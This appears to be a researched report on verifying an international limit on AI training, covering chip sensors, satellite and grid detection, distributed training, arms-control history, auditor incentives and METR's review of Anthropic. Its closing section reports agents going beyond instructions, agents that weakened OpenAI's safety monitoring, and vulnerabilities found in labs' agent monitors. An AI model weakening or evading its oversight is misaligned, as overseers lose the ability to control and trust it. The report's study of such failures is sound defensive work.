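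At a rate of one false alarm per 8.8 hours, putting one sensor on each of the facility's 100,000 chips would produce about 11,400 false alarms an hour. This estimate is based on a single alarm, so if false alarms occur at random, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 300 to 63,000 an hour. The chip was also idle for all but about half an hour of the 8.8 hours, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms while chips are busy.

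The monitor could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when hundreds of chips raised one together. If each false alarm lasted ten seconds, about 32 of the 100,000 chips would be giving one at any moment, while a run that reached 10^25 operations within a month would occupy about 10,000 chips. Ignoring isolated alarms would work well if the false alarms were independent. But if a routine software update made every chip look unusual at once, the monitor would see much the same pattern as a forbidden run. Kimpson tested only one chip, so the experiment can't show how often that would happen.

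The method also depends on the reference, the recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of it, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. Inspectors would at least notice that something was wrong. A corrupt reference is more dangerous. If the operator trained a model while the inspectors were recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training and raise no alarms on declared work, so the operator would appear to be complying.

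Inspectors can test for this by giving the monitor work that they know to be training. In Kimpson's test, a working monitor flagged all of the ordinary training, and one that had failed silently flagged only 0.17 percent. But Kimpson also found that a corrupt reference could hide one kind of disguised training while the monitor still caught almost all ordinary training. Inspectors therefore need test cases that closely resemble permitted work, and they need to be sure that nobody is training while they make the recordings.

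An alarm means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. Kimpson's monitor sounded the alarm almost continuously during harmless computing unrelated to AI, because nobody had declared it. An operator with many models and changing demand would have to declare and record far more activities than Kimpson did. The model in the experiment had 168 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as Maverick. Kimpson also did not test an operator who adjusted the disguises to beat the monitor. The results are encouraging for such a cheap sensor, but they don't show that it would work in a large data centre against a government trying to deceive it.

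### Six layers and how ready they are

No single method covers the whole check, so Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, based on existing research and 18 interviews with experts. They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and the layers would be largely independent of one another.

| Layer | What it would contribute | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
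| Security features in chips | Records of what each chip ran | Severe security problems, and some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, to compare with declared jobs | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Outside sensors | A check that the declared jobs account for the chips' activity | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for trusted clusters |
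| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff who know of a violation | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Some people can lie without detection |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the other side's help | Other countries may be unable to confirm it |

The layers that rely on people are closest to being ready. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to implement, and interviews and intelligence work have long precedents. An engineer may know why the company ran a job, which no sensor can detect, as well as how much power it used.

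It is hard to say how well these layers would work. If 50 people knew about a forbidden run and each had an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would report it would be 64 percent. If only ten people knew, the chance would fall to 18 percent. A company might need many people for a large training run, but AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code, so that number may be falling.

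The technical layers need much more work. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues thought a cheat could probably evade the layers on and beside the chips until researchers had made substantial progress. They could outline a plausible solution to every problem they had found, but many of the devices had not been built or tested.

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart similarly concluded that the vast majority of the approaches they studied needed years of research. They were more hopeful about one approach, a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip and could compare the chip's memory with the declared job. They thought engineers could probably design and test it in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In May 2026, *AViD Workshop 2026* still described many of the methods as not ready for large-scale use.

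*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can verify it, so the slow progress is a political problem as well as a technical one. If governments signed an agreement now, they could count the chips in the example facility, put cameras at its doors and question its staff, but they could not yet show from the chips' activity that fewer than 7 million of the 72 million chip-hours had gone into a forbidden run. Until the technical layers are ready, they would have to restrict the connections between chips, switch some of the chips off, or accept that they cannot rule out such a run.

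## Finding undeclared chips and hidden training

Inspectors can check a data centre only if they know it exists. A government that wanted to train a forbidden model could leave one building off its declaration, and the tags, logs and sensors at its declared sites would record no violation.

Koopmanschap and Barten think verification is most likely to fail at finding undeclared facilities. If inspectors can't tell what a declared facility is computing, they can insist that its owner switch it off, and then check that it stays off. They can't do that with a facility they haven't found. They also have to search a whole country, and the smaller the facility, the more buildings look like it.

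*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gave an early list of ten methods. Governments could use five without the suspect's permission: satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three involved inspecting data centres, chip factories and AI developers, and two relied on chips that report their location or use. The list has held up fairly well, but it gave little idea of how small a facility each method could find, which later researchers have tried to estimate. Some have also shifted focus from buildings to chips. Scher and Thiergart argued for this in 2025, partly because about 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so power capacity alone would not identify a secret one.

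### Chip records

New chips are the easiest to track because few factories make them. If an agreement required tracking each chip from the factory to a declared facility, inspectors could notice a missing delivery within days. Chips sold before the agreement are harder to track because inspectors have to reconstruct where they went.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says a census based on chip makers' records could reach very high coverage fairly easily, because a few multinational companies own most of the chips. Public data are much less complete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents (chips counted by their computing power relative to an H100) to an owner. Epoch AI had located the facilities holding only 15 percent of the total, though it was looking only for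 large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify many of the remaining owners, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. Governments could do better because they can demand sales records, but even a census that found 95 percent of the chips would miss about a million.

Honest mistakes can be just as large. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* reported that the world total had been about a million H100-equivalents too high because Epoch had not subtracted Oracle's chips from the "Other" category.

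Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can evade a government's controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China in breach of American export controls by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3 percent of the world's stock, and similar to what the AI company xAI had at the time. Public allegations account for nearly 300,000. The rest depends on how much smuggling goes undetected, and Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of all smuggling. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000, but the two estimates are not fully independent because both draw on an earlier model by the Center for a New American Security.

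The Chinese government may know about these chips, and could declare them if it signed a treaty. If it chose not to, 660,000 H100s could carry out 10^26 operations in about four days, at the 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip assumed earlier. A tenth of them would need about six weeks. But somebody would first have to bring the chips together, and some dealers describe orders of only a few hundred at a time.

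Evidence from records also tends to emerge late. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in September 2026 that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports. *5G CATS* (2026) describes charges that American prosecutors brought in August 2025 over exports that had allegedly begun in October 2022. Such delays may be acceptable for punishing smugglers, but a forbidden training run could be over in three months.

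### Satellite and heat images

A large group of chips needs a building, a power supply and cooling. The table, which draws on Koopmanschap and Barten, lists the outward signs of undisguised facilities. The times assume H100s running continuously.

| Chips at one site | What an image might show | Time for 10^25 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large site with heavy cooling equipment | 3 days | 1 month |
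| 10,000 | Cooling towers beside an unusually small building | 1 month | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 100 | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 8 years | 79 years |

Satellites are good at detecting data centres with at least about 10,000 chips, which draw roughly 10 megawatts. One image classifier found every data centre above that level in its test sample and missed all four below it. Four is a tiny sample, but the result makes sense because smaller sites use the same cooling equipment as many other businesses. Scher and colleagues think governments could locate large data centres within days or weeks. Satellite images might also reveal one under construction, before it is used for training.

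Wasil and colleagues considered infrared images particularly promising because heat is difficult to mask. But Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, later concluded that heat sensors would probably miss a working underwater facility except in shallow, calm water. Satellites would have a better chance of seeing the ships that built and serviced it. Only about 60 cable-laying vessels exist worldwide, and they normally broadcast their positions. Teague and colleagues consider underwater sites an unlikely choice for anyone trying to cheat, partly because large training runs need frequent repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days.

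### Electricity use

Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites if the government searching for them controls the grid. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, examined sites with 16 H100s, the most that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave unregistered. With cooling, such a site draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. It would stand out on a domestic meter, and also on most commercial meters, because its power use wouldn't fall at night as a business's does.

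Utilities already look for hidden electricity use. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. The power company compared the electricity entering each part of its network with the amount its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent. Parshall estimates that each growing site used 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as 16 chips use.

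A site that shares a meter with a much larger customer would not show up this way, so inspectors would have to visit some buildings. Parshall estimates that a run of 10^26 operations would need about 130 sites of 16 chips over two years, and that about 235,000 American sites use enough power to hide such a site. Fewer than 3,000 random visits a year would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 130 before the run finished. American workplace-safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year. A faster run would need proportionally more sites, so the same rate of visits would give about the same chance.

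For a run of 10^25 operations, the number of sites falls to 13, and the visits needed rise to about 24,000 a year. All these figures assume that inspectors detect the violation whenever they visit an offending building. If they missed it half the time, they would need about twice as many visits. Parshall also leaves out sites that generate their own power and assumes that inspectors can trust the grid data. That assumption is reasonable when an American agency is looking for an American company, but much less so when it is looking for a Chinese state project.

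### Intelligence and whistleblowers

If a state didn't cooperate, other governments would rely on their intelligence agencies, which can combine images with intercepted messages, informants and payment records. Scher and colleagues think these agencies could probably find data centres as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state works hard to conceal them. The disagreement matters because 50,000 chips could complete 10^26 operations in about two months. Outsiders can't settle it because the agencies don't publish what they can detect.

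Whistleblowers can expose a project of any size. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties, and three of them shared $83 million after exposing misconduct at Merrill Lynch. The US Senate has passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reporting chip smuggling. Rewards are less useful to someone whose government monitors their phone and can imprison their family. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggested that inspectors regularly interview staff in person.

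A whistleblower might come forward in the first week, after many years, as the defectors from the Soviet biological weapons programme did, or never.

The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate how much compute a secret project could acquire despite these methods. According to figures quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a competent Chinese effort that began a year before a deal could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. If the world total were 20 million H100-equivalents, that would be 20,000 to 280,000, enough to perform 10^26 operations in five months at the low end or ten days at the high end. The AI Futures Project's own median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for detection, which implies a much larger world stock by the time of the deal. That seems likely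 if current growth continues, since Epoch AI finds that new computing capacity is doubling every nine months.

### One run over many small sites

Most of this evidence gets weaker if a developer divides one training run among many sites. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their changes, so they do not need to exchange data constantly. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that developers have already trained several frontier models across more than one data centre, but those were large, well-connected facilities.

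The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the draft treaty, investigated whether small sites could do the same. Its post *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) summarised the work, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gave the details a month later. Rahman assumed a well-funded developer with up to two years, ordinary internet connections, and no site above the 16-chip limit.

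In Rahman's simulation, a training run of 10^24 operations, the most the draft treaty allows, would take two sites and $1.6 million of hardware. A run of 10^25 would take 34 sites and $31 million, and a run of 10^26 would take about 4,700 sites and $3.8 billion. The largest run would produce a model only about as good as one that an ordinary data centre could train with 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth as many.

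The bigger estimates are uncertain. Rahman fitted the simulator to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and the largest published run of this type used 4.8 × 10^23 operations. The result also depends heavily on internet speed. Parshall adapted the same simulator but assumed a connection ten times faster, and found that about 300 sites would be enough for 10^26 operations, even under MIRI's revised rules.

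MIRI's revised rule would also require owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The original rule counted only processing speed, so a site could stay under the limit while holding a larger model than the treaty's drafters intended. According to the April post, the memory limit would nearly double a cheat's costs, and the cheat would need five times as many sites. The later paper estimates a cost increase of about 50 percent for a training run of 10^25 operations.

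MIRI concluded that the new limit, a count of existing chips, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections would together make it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep such a network secret. Its argument about whistleblowers assumes tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would need only 34 sites, or perhaps 170 under the memory limit, and Parshall thinks one or two technicians could maintain 130 sites. Rahman is also more guarded in the full paper, rating whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private developers but weak against states.

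A site with 16 chips is legal if it works alone, and Rahman warns that a regulator who found one might be unable to show that it belonged to a network. Parshall's figure of 3,000 visits assumes that finding one site is enough. MIRI hopes that an inspector could trace the connections from that site to the rest of the network, which is plausible but untested.

### Why compute thresholds age

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later. Rahman uses a lower rate for pretraining today, three times a year, and assumes that tight limits on research would reduce it to 1.5.

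| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10^24 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.6 years |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.2 years |
| 1.5 times | 6.7 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^25 | 11.4 years |

Suppose that when an agreement begins, training a model takes 100,000 chips one month. At the sixfold rate, 10,000 chips could do the same work in a month after about 15 months, and 2,800 could after two years. Satellites should detect the original project but would probably miss one that small. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' performance per watt also grows about 1.6 times a year, so for a project with the latest chips and algorithms, the electricity needed for the same result would fall almost tenfold each year.

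A secret project would fall behind this schedule if it couldn't get new chips or didn't know the latest methods. But compute limits already miss important models. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high. A ceiling of 10^26 would have allowed most of these models, and an outsider relying on those estimates to enforce it might have accused Anthropic of breaking it.

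### What to do about a falling threshold

One reply is to lower the limit as algorithms improve. This keeps the rule aimed at the same level of danger, but monitors have to find smaller projects. On Parshall's figures, lowering the limit from 10^26 to 10^25 operations requires about nine times as many inspections. A lower limit also brings more companies and universities under the rule, and more people have the means to break it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitors to lose the ability to find hidden sites well before they lose the ability to track new chips or supervise declared ones.

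Governments could instead restrict research that reduces the computation needed for training. If this slowed the yearly efficiency gain from a factor of six to a factor of 1.5, a model that initially took 10^26 operations to train would still need more than 10^24 for about 11 years, instead of less than three. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 possible ways to check compliance, some aimed at secret projects, though research would still be harder to check than chips.

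The treaty would also give a cheat more time. A training run is not worth continuing if someone who starts later, with better technology and more money, will finish first. Rahman uses a formula from Epoch AI in which the longest worthwhile run is 1/(*h* + *s* + *i*) years, where *h*, *s* and *i* are the continuous growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At today's rates, the limit is about four and a half months. The treaty's restrictions would slow this growth and raise the limit to about two years, so the same run would need less than a fifth as many chips. Monitors would have longer to find the project, but they would be looking for a much smaller group of chips.

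Others treat an agreement as a way to buy time. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, with its target of 2040, assumes that people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Monitors then have an easier job, because they only have to keep secret projects small and slow for a limited period. But governments have to use that period to improve their detection methods, and decide in advance what they will do when a dangerous run no longer needs a site they can find. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that distributed training could make frontier runs physically undetectable within a decade. If algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, governments that rely on satellites may have less than two years.

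## Whether the monitors themselves can be relied on

A government that receives a clean inspection result still has to decide whether to believe it. Suppose American engineers install a sensor in a Chinese data centre to check that nobody is training a forbidden model. The American government has to trust readings from a building that China controls, while the Chinese government has to trust that the sensor measures only what the treaty allows and isn't gathering secrets for American intelligence. Addressing one government's fear can make the other's worse. If the Americans seal the sensor to prevent tampering, the Chinese can't check what is inside, but letting the Chinese build it would leave the Americans unsure that the readings are real.

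The fear of spying has a good historical basis. The political scientist Jane Vaynman reports in her article *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that American and Soviet arms inspection teams routinely had an intelligence component, and that both governments quietly accepted this.

### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this double problem is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. They consider the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, incomplete because it doesn't explain why states refuse to prove their compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time.

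In their model, one state could arm and the other could respond, for example by attacking or building more weapons. A treaty between them requires monitoring that is good enough to make secret arming not worth the risk, but that doesn't reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the treaty.

Suppose inspections must have at least a 70 percent chance of detecting a violation to deter it, and the inspected state can safely allow enough access for an 80 percent chance. Any level of inspection between the two would work. But if the inspectors had to walk past secret missile bunkers, the safe limit might fall to 60 percent. No level of inspection would then satisfy both states, even if both preferred the treaty to an arms race.

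If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, a treaty would be possible however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could safely allow more inspection until cheating became hopeless. With AI, a decisive lead could make the temptation enormous. On this theory, that alone doesn't rule out a treaty, but the treaty would need very thorough monitoring, which is likely to expose more secrets. The model relies on some generous assumptions, including that monitoring costs nothing and never raises a false alarm.

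Coe and Vaynman also give a reason a ban may need closer monitoring than a limit. A state allowed 100 nuclear weapons gains little by hiding one more, but a single hidden weapon could matter a great deal if no other state had any. A ban on AI training could need closer monitoring for the same reason.

Their most troubling example is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein's government believed that the United States would use them to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. A country that is complying with a treaty may still have other reasons to obstruct inspections.

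Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France wanted them to watch Germany. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count without permission. During the Cold War, most agreements between the superpowers likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

The arms races this theory covers account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. But it is hard to tell whether a government fears spies or is using them as an excuse to reject a treaty it dislikes. Coe and Vaynman think that domestic opponents can block treaties only because inspections usually pose a real security risk. That seems too strong, given Daley's point that talks on inspecting biological facilities also failed over export controls and other ordinary political disputes. According to a New Books Network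 summary, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives domestic politics a larger role and argues that the uncertainty after a change of leader can make an agreement possible.

The conflict is likely to be severe for AI because one data centre may serve ordinary customers, a research laboratory and an intelligence agency. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspections expose fewer unrelated secrets. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, considers AI oversight most feasible when it relies on many compliance mechanisms rather than on highly intrusive inspections.

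### What better analysis exposes

AI software could find violations in dull technical records without foreign inspectors entering the building. In August 2026, Daley argued that this better analysis would also expose more secrets.

Suppose a company reports only its total chip-hours each week. An analyst could combine the totals with satellite images, electricity use, job advertisements and published papers to work out when the company starts a new model and how often its chips fail. A rival government could also store the records and analyse them again with better software in 2030. A country deciding what to disclose today therefore has to guess what analysts could infer from it with future systems.

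Daley expects this to set off a vicious circle. A country that fears such inferences will hand over less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the treaty then use that uncertainty to demand more access, which makes the first country more fearful. A better monitor could therefore leave the two countries with fewer agreements they would both accept.

How far this happens depends on where the data are analysed. If they go to a rival's capital, better software will extract more from them. If the software runs in a sealed room at the data centre and sends out only a yes or a no, a better version could catch more violations without revealing much else. Daley wants a similar property, which he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to verify what the monitor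 collected, kept and passed on.

He says it is conjecture whether this would work against a hostile state. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, which is much less than securing a whole treaty would require. A sealed room also doesn't protect against satellites or spies, but countries face those with or without a treaty.

### Equipment that both sides can accept

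The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a small version of this problem in 1988, when they set out to measure each other's underground nuclear explosions. The Americans preferred a method that used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and instruments timed how quickly it got shorter. A bigger explosion produces a faster shock wave, so the yield could be worked out from the timing.

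This could be more accurate than distant seismometers, but it was much more intrusive. It brought foreign technicians and electronics close to a live nuclear weapon, and the cable might pick up signals that revealed something about the weapon's design.

The American and Soviet governments tried out their methods for measuring nuclear explosions in the Joint Verification Experiment. On 17 August 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The host country also measured each explosion, so the two sides could compare results. Before they agreed on new verification rules, each side had therefore learned what the other's equipment could do and what it had to measure.

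As a precaution, the protocol they signed in 1990 required the visiting side to bring two identical sets of measuring equipment. The host chose which set the visitors would use and could examine the other. It could also install devices to block signals that the visitors didn't need.

Random choice makes it risky to hide a spying device. If the visitors rigged one of the two sets, the host would have a 50 percent chance of taking that one away to examine. With more devices, the odds depend on how many a spy needs to rig. Suppose a monitor delivers 20 sensors and the data centre's owner takes ten apart at random. If five contain hidden transmitters, the owner has about a 98 percent chance of picking at least one of them, but if only one does, the chance is 50 percent. A monitor can use the same method on the owner's chips, removing some at random to check whether anyone has altered them.

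All of this assumes that an expert who takes a device apart can recognise tampering. That was reasonable to expect with a cable and a timer, but a modern chip has billions of transistors, and a factory can alter the chip in ways that an ordinary optical inspection will miss. Baker and colleagues say that checking whether a scanned chip matches its published design still needs research.

Another safeguard is to restrict what a device can send out. For nuclear warheads, for example, researchers have worked on information barriers, which take in sensitive measurements and release only what the inspectors need. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* stresses that the inspected state must be able to confirm such a limit for itself. If the state knows that a camera has a high-resolution setting, it won't be reassured by a promise that the camera is using the low-resolution one.

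Even a short message can carry hidden information. In *The History of Subliminal Channels* (1998), the mathematician Gustavus Simmons recalled an American plan from 1978 that would have let the Soviet Union count the missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Sensors would have sent messages with digital signatures that the United States couldn't forge. Simmons found that someone could hide about ten bits of information in a signature, enough to identify the silo, since ten bits can distinguish 1,024 possibilities.

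Narrow outputs therefore protect large secrets much better than small ones. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, contains 6.4 × 10^12 bits. A monitor limited to 300 yes-or-no answers a day would need about 58 million years to leak the whole model, but it could leak the location of a missile in an afternoon.

### A trusted perimeter around untrusted chips

The plan to fingerprint all of a data centre's traffic combines several of these ideas and does not require a chip that both sides trust. Each side uses only its own computers, and the two sets never connect electrically. A passive glass splitter, which has no electronics that could alter the signal, divides the light in the building's fibre-optic cable so that each side receives a copy.

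The monitor's computer can see everything that leaves the building, but it may send home only a running number, a hash of the traffic and a signature, and all three go through the owner first. The owner calculates the same hash separately, so it would notice if the monitor had replaced the hash with stolen data. To avoid the problem Simmons found, the owner should also require a signature method that allows only one valid signature for each message.

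If the monitor wants to check a particular reply from a model, the owner copies the prompt and the model into a sealed room in the same building, where each side has a computer. The two computers repeat the calculation, and only a signed verdict leaves the room.

This plan divides up the trust cleverly, and most of the parts already exist. Its main weakness is that it monitors only traffic crossing the perimeter. An owner could train a forbidden model inside the building with little outside traffic, so the monitor would still have to account for how the chips' time was used. The plan's designer also intended it mainly for inference. Re-running part of a large training job might require the whole data centre to stop its other work.

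Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but they think a few years of serious work could make this possible. One scheme they describe would use simple, single-purpose devices in ordinary data centres, along with a special data centre that both sides had checked.

### Chips in the owner's hands

Attestation requires a monitor to trust a chip in the inspected party's own building. In October 2025, several academic teams reported that they had used cheap equipment to defeat the protected areas of current server processors from Intel or AMD. In some cases they could produce false attestations that looked genuine. One of the studies, *TEE.fail*, found that this also undermined Nvidia's attestation for AI chips, which relies partly on the server's main processor.

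The attacks required physical access to the machine, and the processor makers replied that they had not designed these features to withstand physical attacks. That answer is reasonable for a bank that rents computers from a cloud company and worries mostly about remote hackers. Under an AI treaty, however, the party suspected of cheating may have physical access because it owns the building and employs the guards.

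Monitors could still use attestation as one source of evidence. They would need to protect the servers with seals and cameras, inspect some of them without warning, and compare the chips' reports with measurements taken outside the chips. Giving every chip its own secret key would limit the damage if one key were stolen, especially if monitors kept a register and noticed when the same chip seemed to be in two places.

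A flaw in a chip's design, though, affects every chip of that design. An owner can't quickly replace 100,000 chips, so a treaty that relied on attestation alone might lose most of its evidence the day someone published a new attack.

### Who pays the auditor

Human monitors can fail even when their instruments work. The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where certain industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid their auditors, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing a customer.

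Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the regulator and 473 plants, about half of which kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate readings. Independent engineers visited some of the plants after the audits and repeated a random sample of the measurements.

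Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), when the true figure was 59 percent. A suspicious number of the reported readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

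Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the old system's main problem was its incentives rather than a shortage of honest or competent people. The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so it is harder to say how much each one contributed. Random assignment, for example, might have achieved much less without the repeat measurements.

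Six AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The companies will apparently choose and pay the auditors themselves, as Gujarat's plants did. This gives the auditors a reason to please the companies, though it doesn't mean they will lie. An AI treaty or national law could instead collect a fee from every large developer to pay the auditors, and let a regulator assign them.

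Assigning auditors at random would be harder for AI than for smoke. Few organisations can assess a frontier model, and a company would have to trust each of them with its secrets. But the regulator could choose at random from a short approved list and rotate the auditors. Re-checks should work well for counts of chips or chip-hours, where two teams can measure the same thing, but they would be less decisive for judging whether a model is safe.

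### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 avoided one of Gujarat's problems because Anthropic didn't pay for it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and test results. METR did accept free tokens to use Anthropic's models for the work. METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million from other sources in six months.

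But METR depended on Anthropic for access. Anthropic could decline individual requests, as Brinsa notes, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, nor did it get to. Anthropic could also redact non-public information. It made extensive redactions, which it said protected details that could help other developers move faster.

This is a real reason, since one purpose of the assessment was to find out whether AI development was already accelerating dangerously. But it is also convenient for a company to decide which evidence the public may see. METR said the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

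The agreement did give METR the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers could see roughly where the gaps were, although they couldn't judge the missing material.

METR has disclosed problems despite depending on access. In May, for example, it disclosed that its review of Anthropic's February risk report had found that the company counted a missing survey response as negative. But METR has not always presented itself as a watchdog. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* stated that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

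Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own a stake in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. It also announces that a METR team will have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. The access lets METR see much more of the company, but it also means METR has more to lose if relations worsen and Anthropic withdraws it.

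Re-checks like Gujarat's could help without requiring Anthropic to publish its secrets. A second team, chosen by a regulator, could examine the same unredacted evidence and report only whether it supported METR's conclusions. A legal right of access would also help, because the evaluator could return without relying on the company's goodwill.

Every additional team is another place where secrets could leak. METR (2026) described two security incidents of its own that year. In March attackers stole a key to public AI models, and in May others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. An AI company can reasonably ask how well its inspectors protect what they learn.

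### AI systems as monitors

No team of people could read every job log from 100,000 chips, so AI systems would probably do much of the checking. In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for an AI monitor that reviews the actions of its coding agent and blocks dangerous ones. The monitor wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions. It missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data where it shouldn't go, and 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions.

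With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. In a data centre that ran a million jobs a month, a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent would mean 4,000 alarms a month to investigate. Sorting training jobs is a different task, so a treaty monitor's error rates could be higher or lower, but these results give a rough idea of how imperfect it might be.

Anyone trying to cheat would also look for the monitor's weak points, which an average error rate doesn't measure. A METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its agents, and another METR employee and someone from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's. METR reports that both tests found several new vulnerabilities. A government trying to defeat a treaty would have much longer. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its own agents had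 weakened the company's safety monitoring.

Measured error rates also apply only while the monitor is running. Testing the accuracy of Anthropic's classifiers when they were on would not have revealed the eleven-month gap in its screening for chemical and biological weapons. Monitors therefore need a simpler system to detect when they stop working, such as an alert when the number of checked conversations suddenly falls.

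### What more monitors can fix

Using several monitors works very well against these errors if the monitors fail independently. If three such monitors each miss 10 percent of violations, the chance that all three miss the same one is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent.

Suppose the three monitors share a flaw that makes them all miss violations 5 percent of the time, and otherwise fail independently. The chance that they all miss a violation is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1 percent, which is 51 times the 0.1 percent chance without the shared flaw. A fourth monitor with the same flaw would lower the chance only to about 5.0 percent. A fourth monitor that missed 10 percent of violations but didn't share the flaw would lower it to about 0.5 percent.

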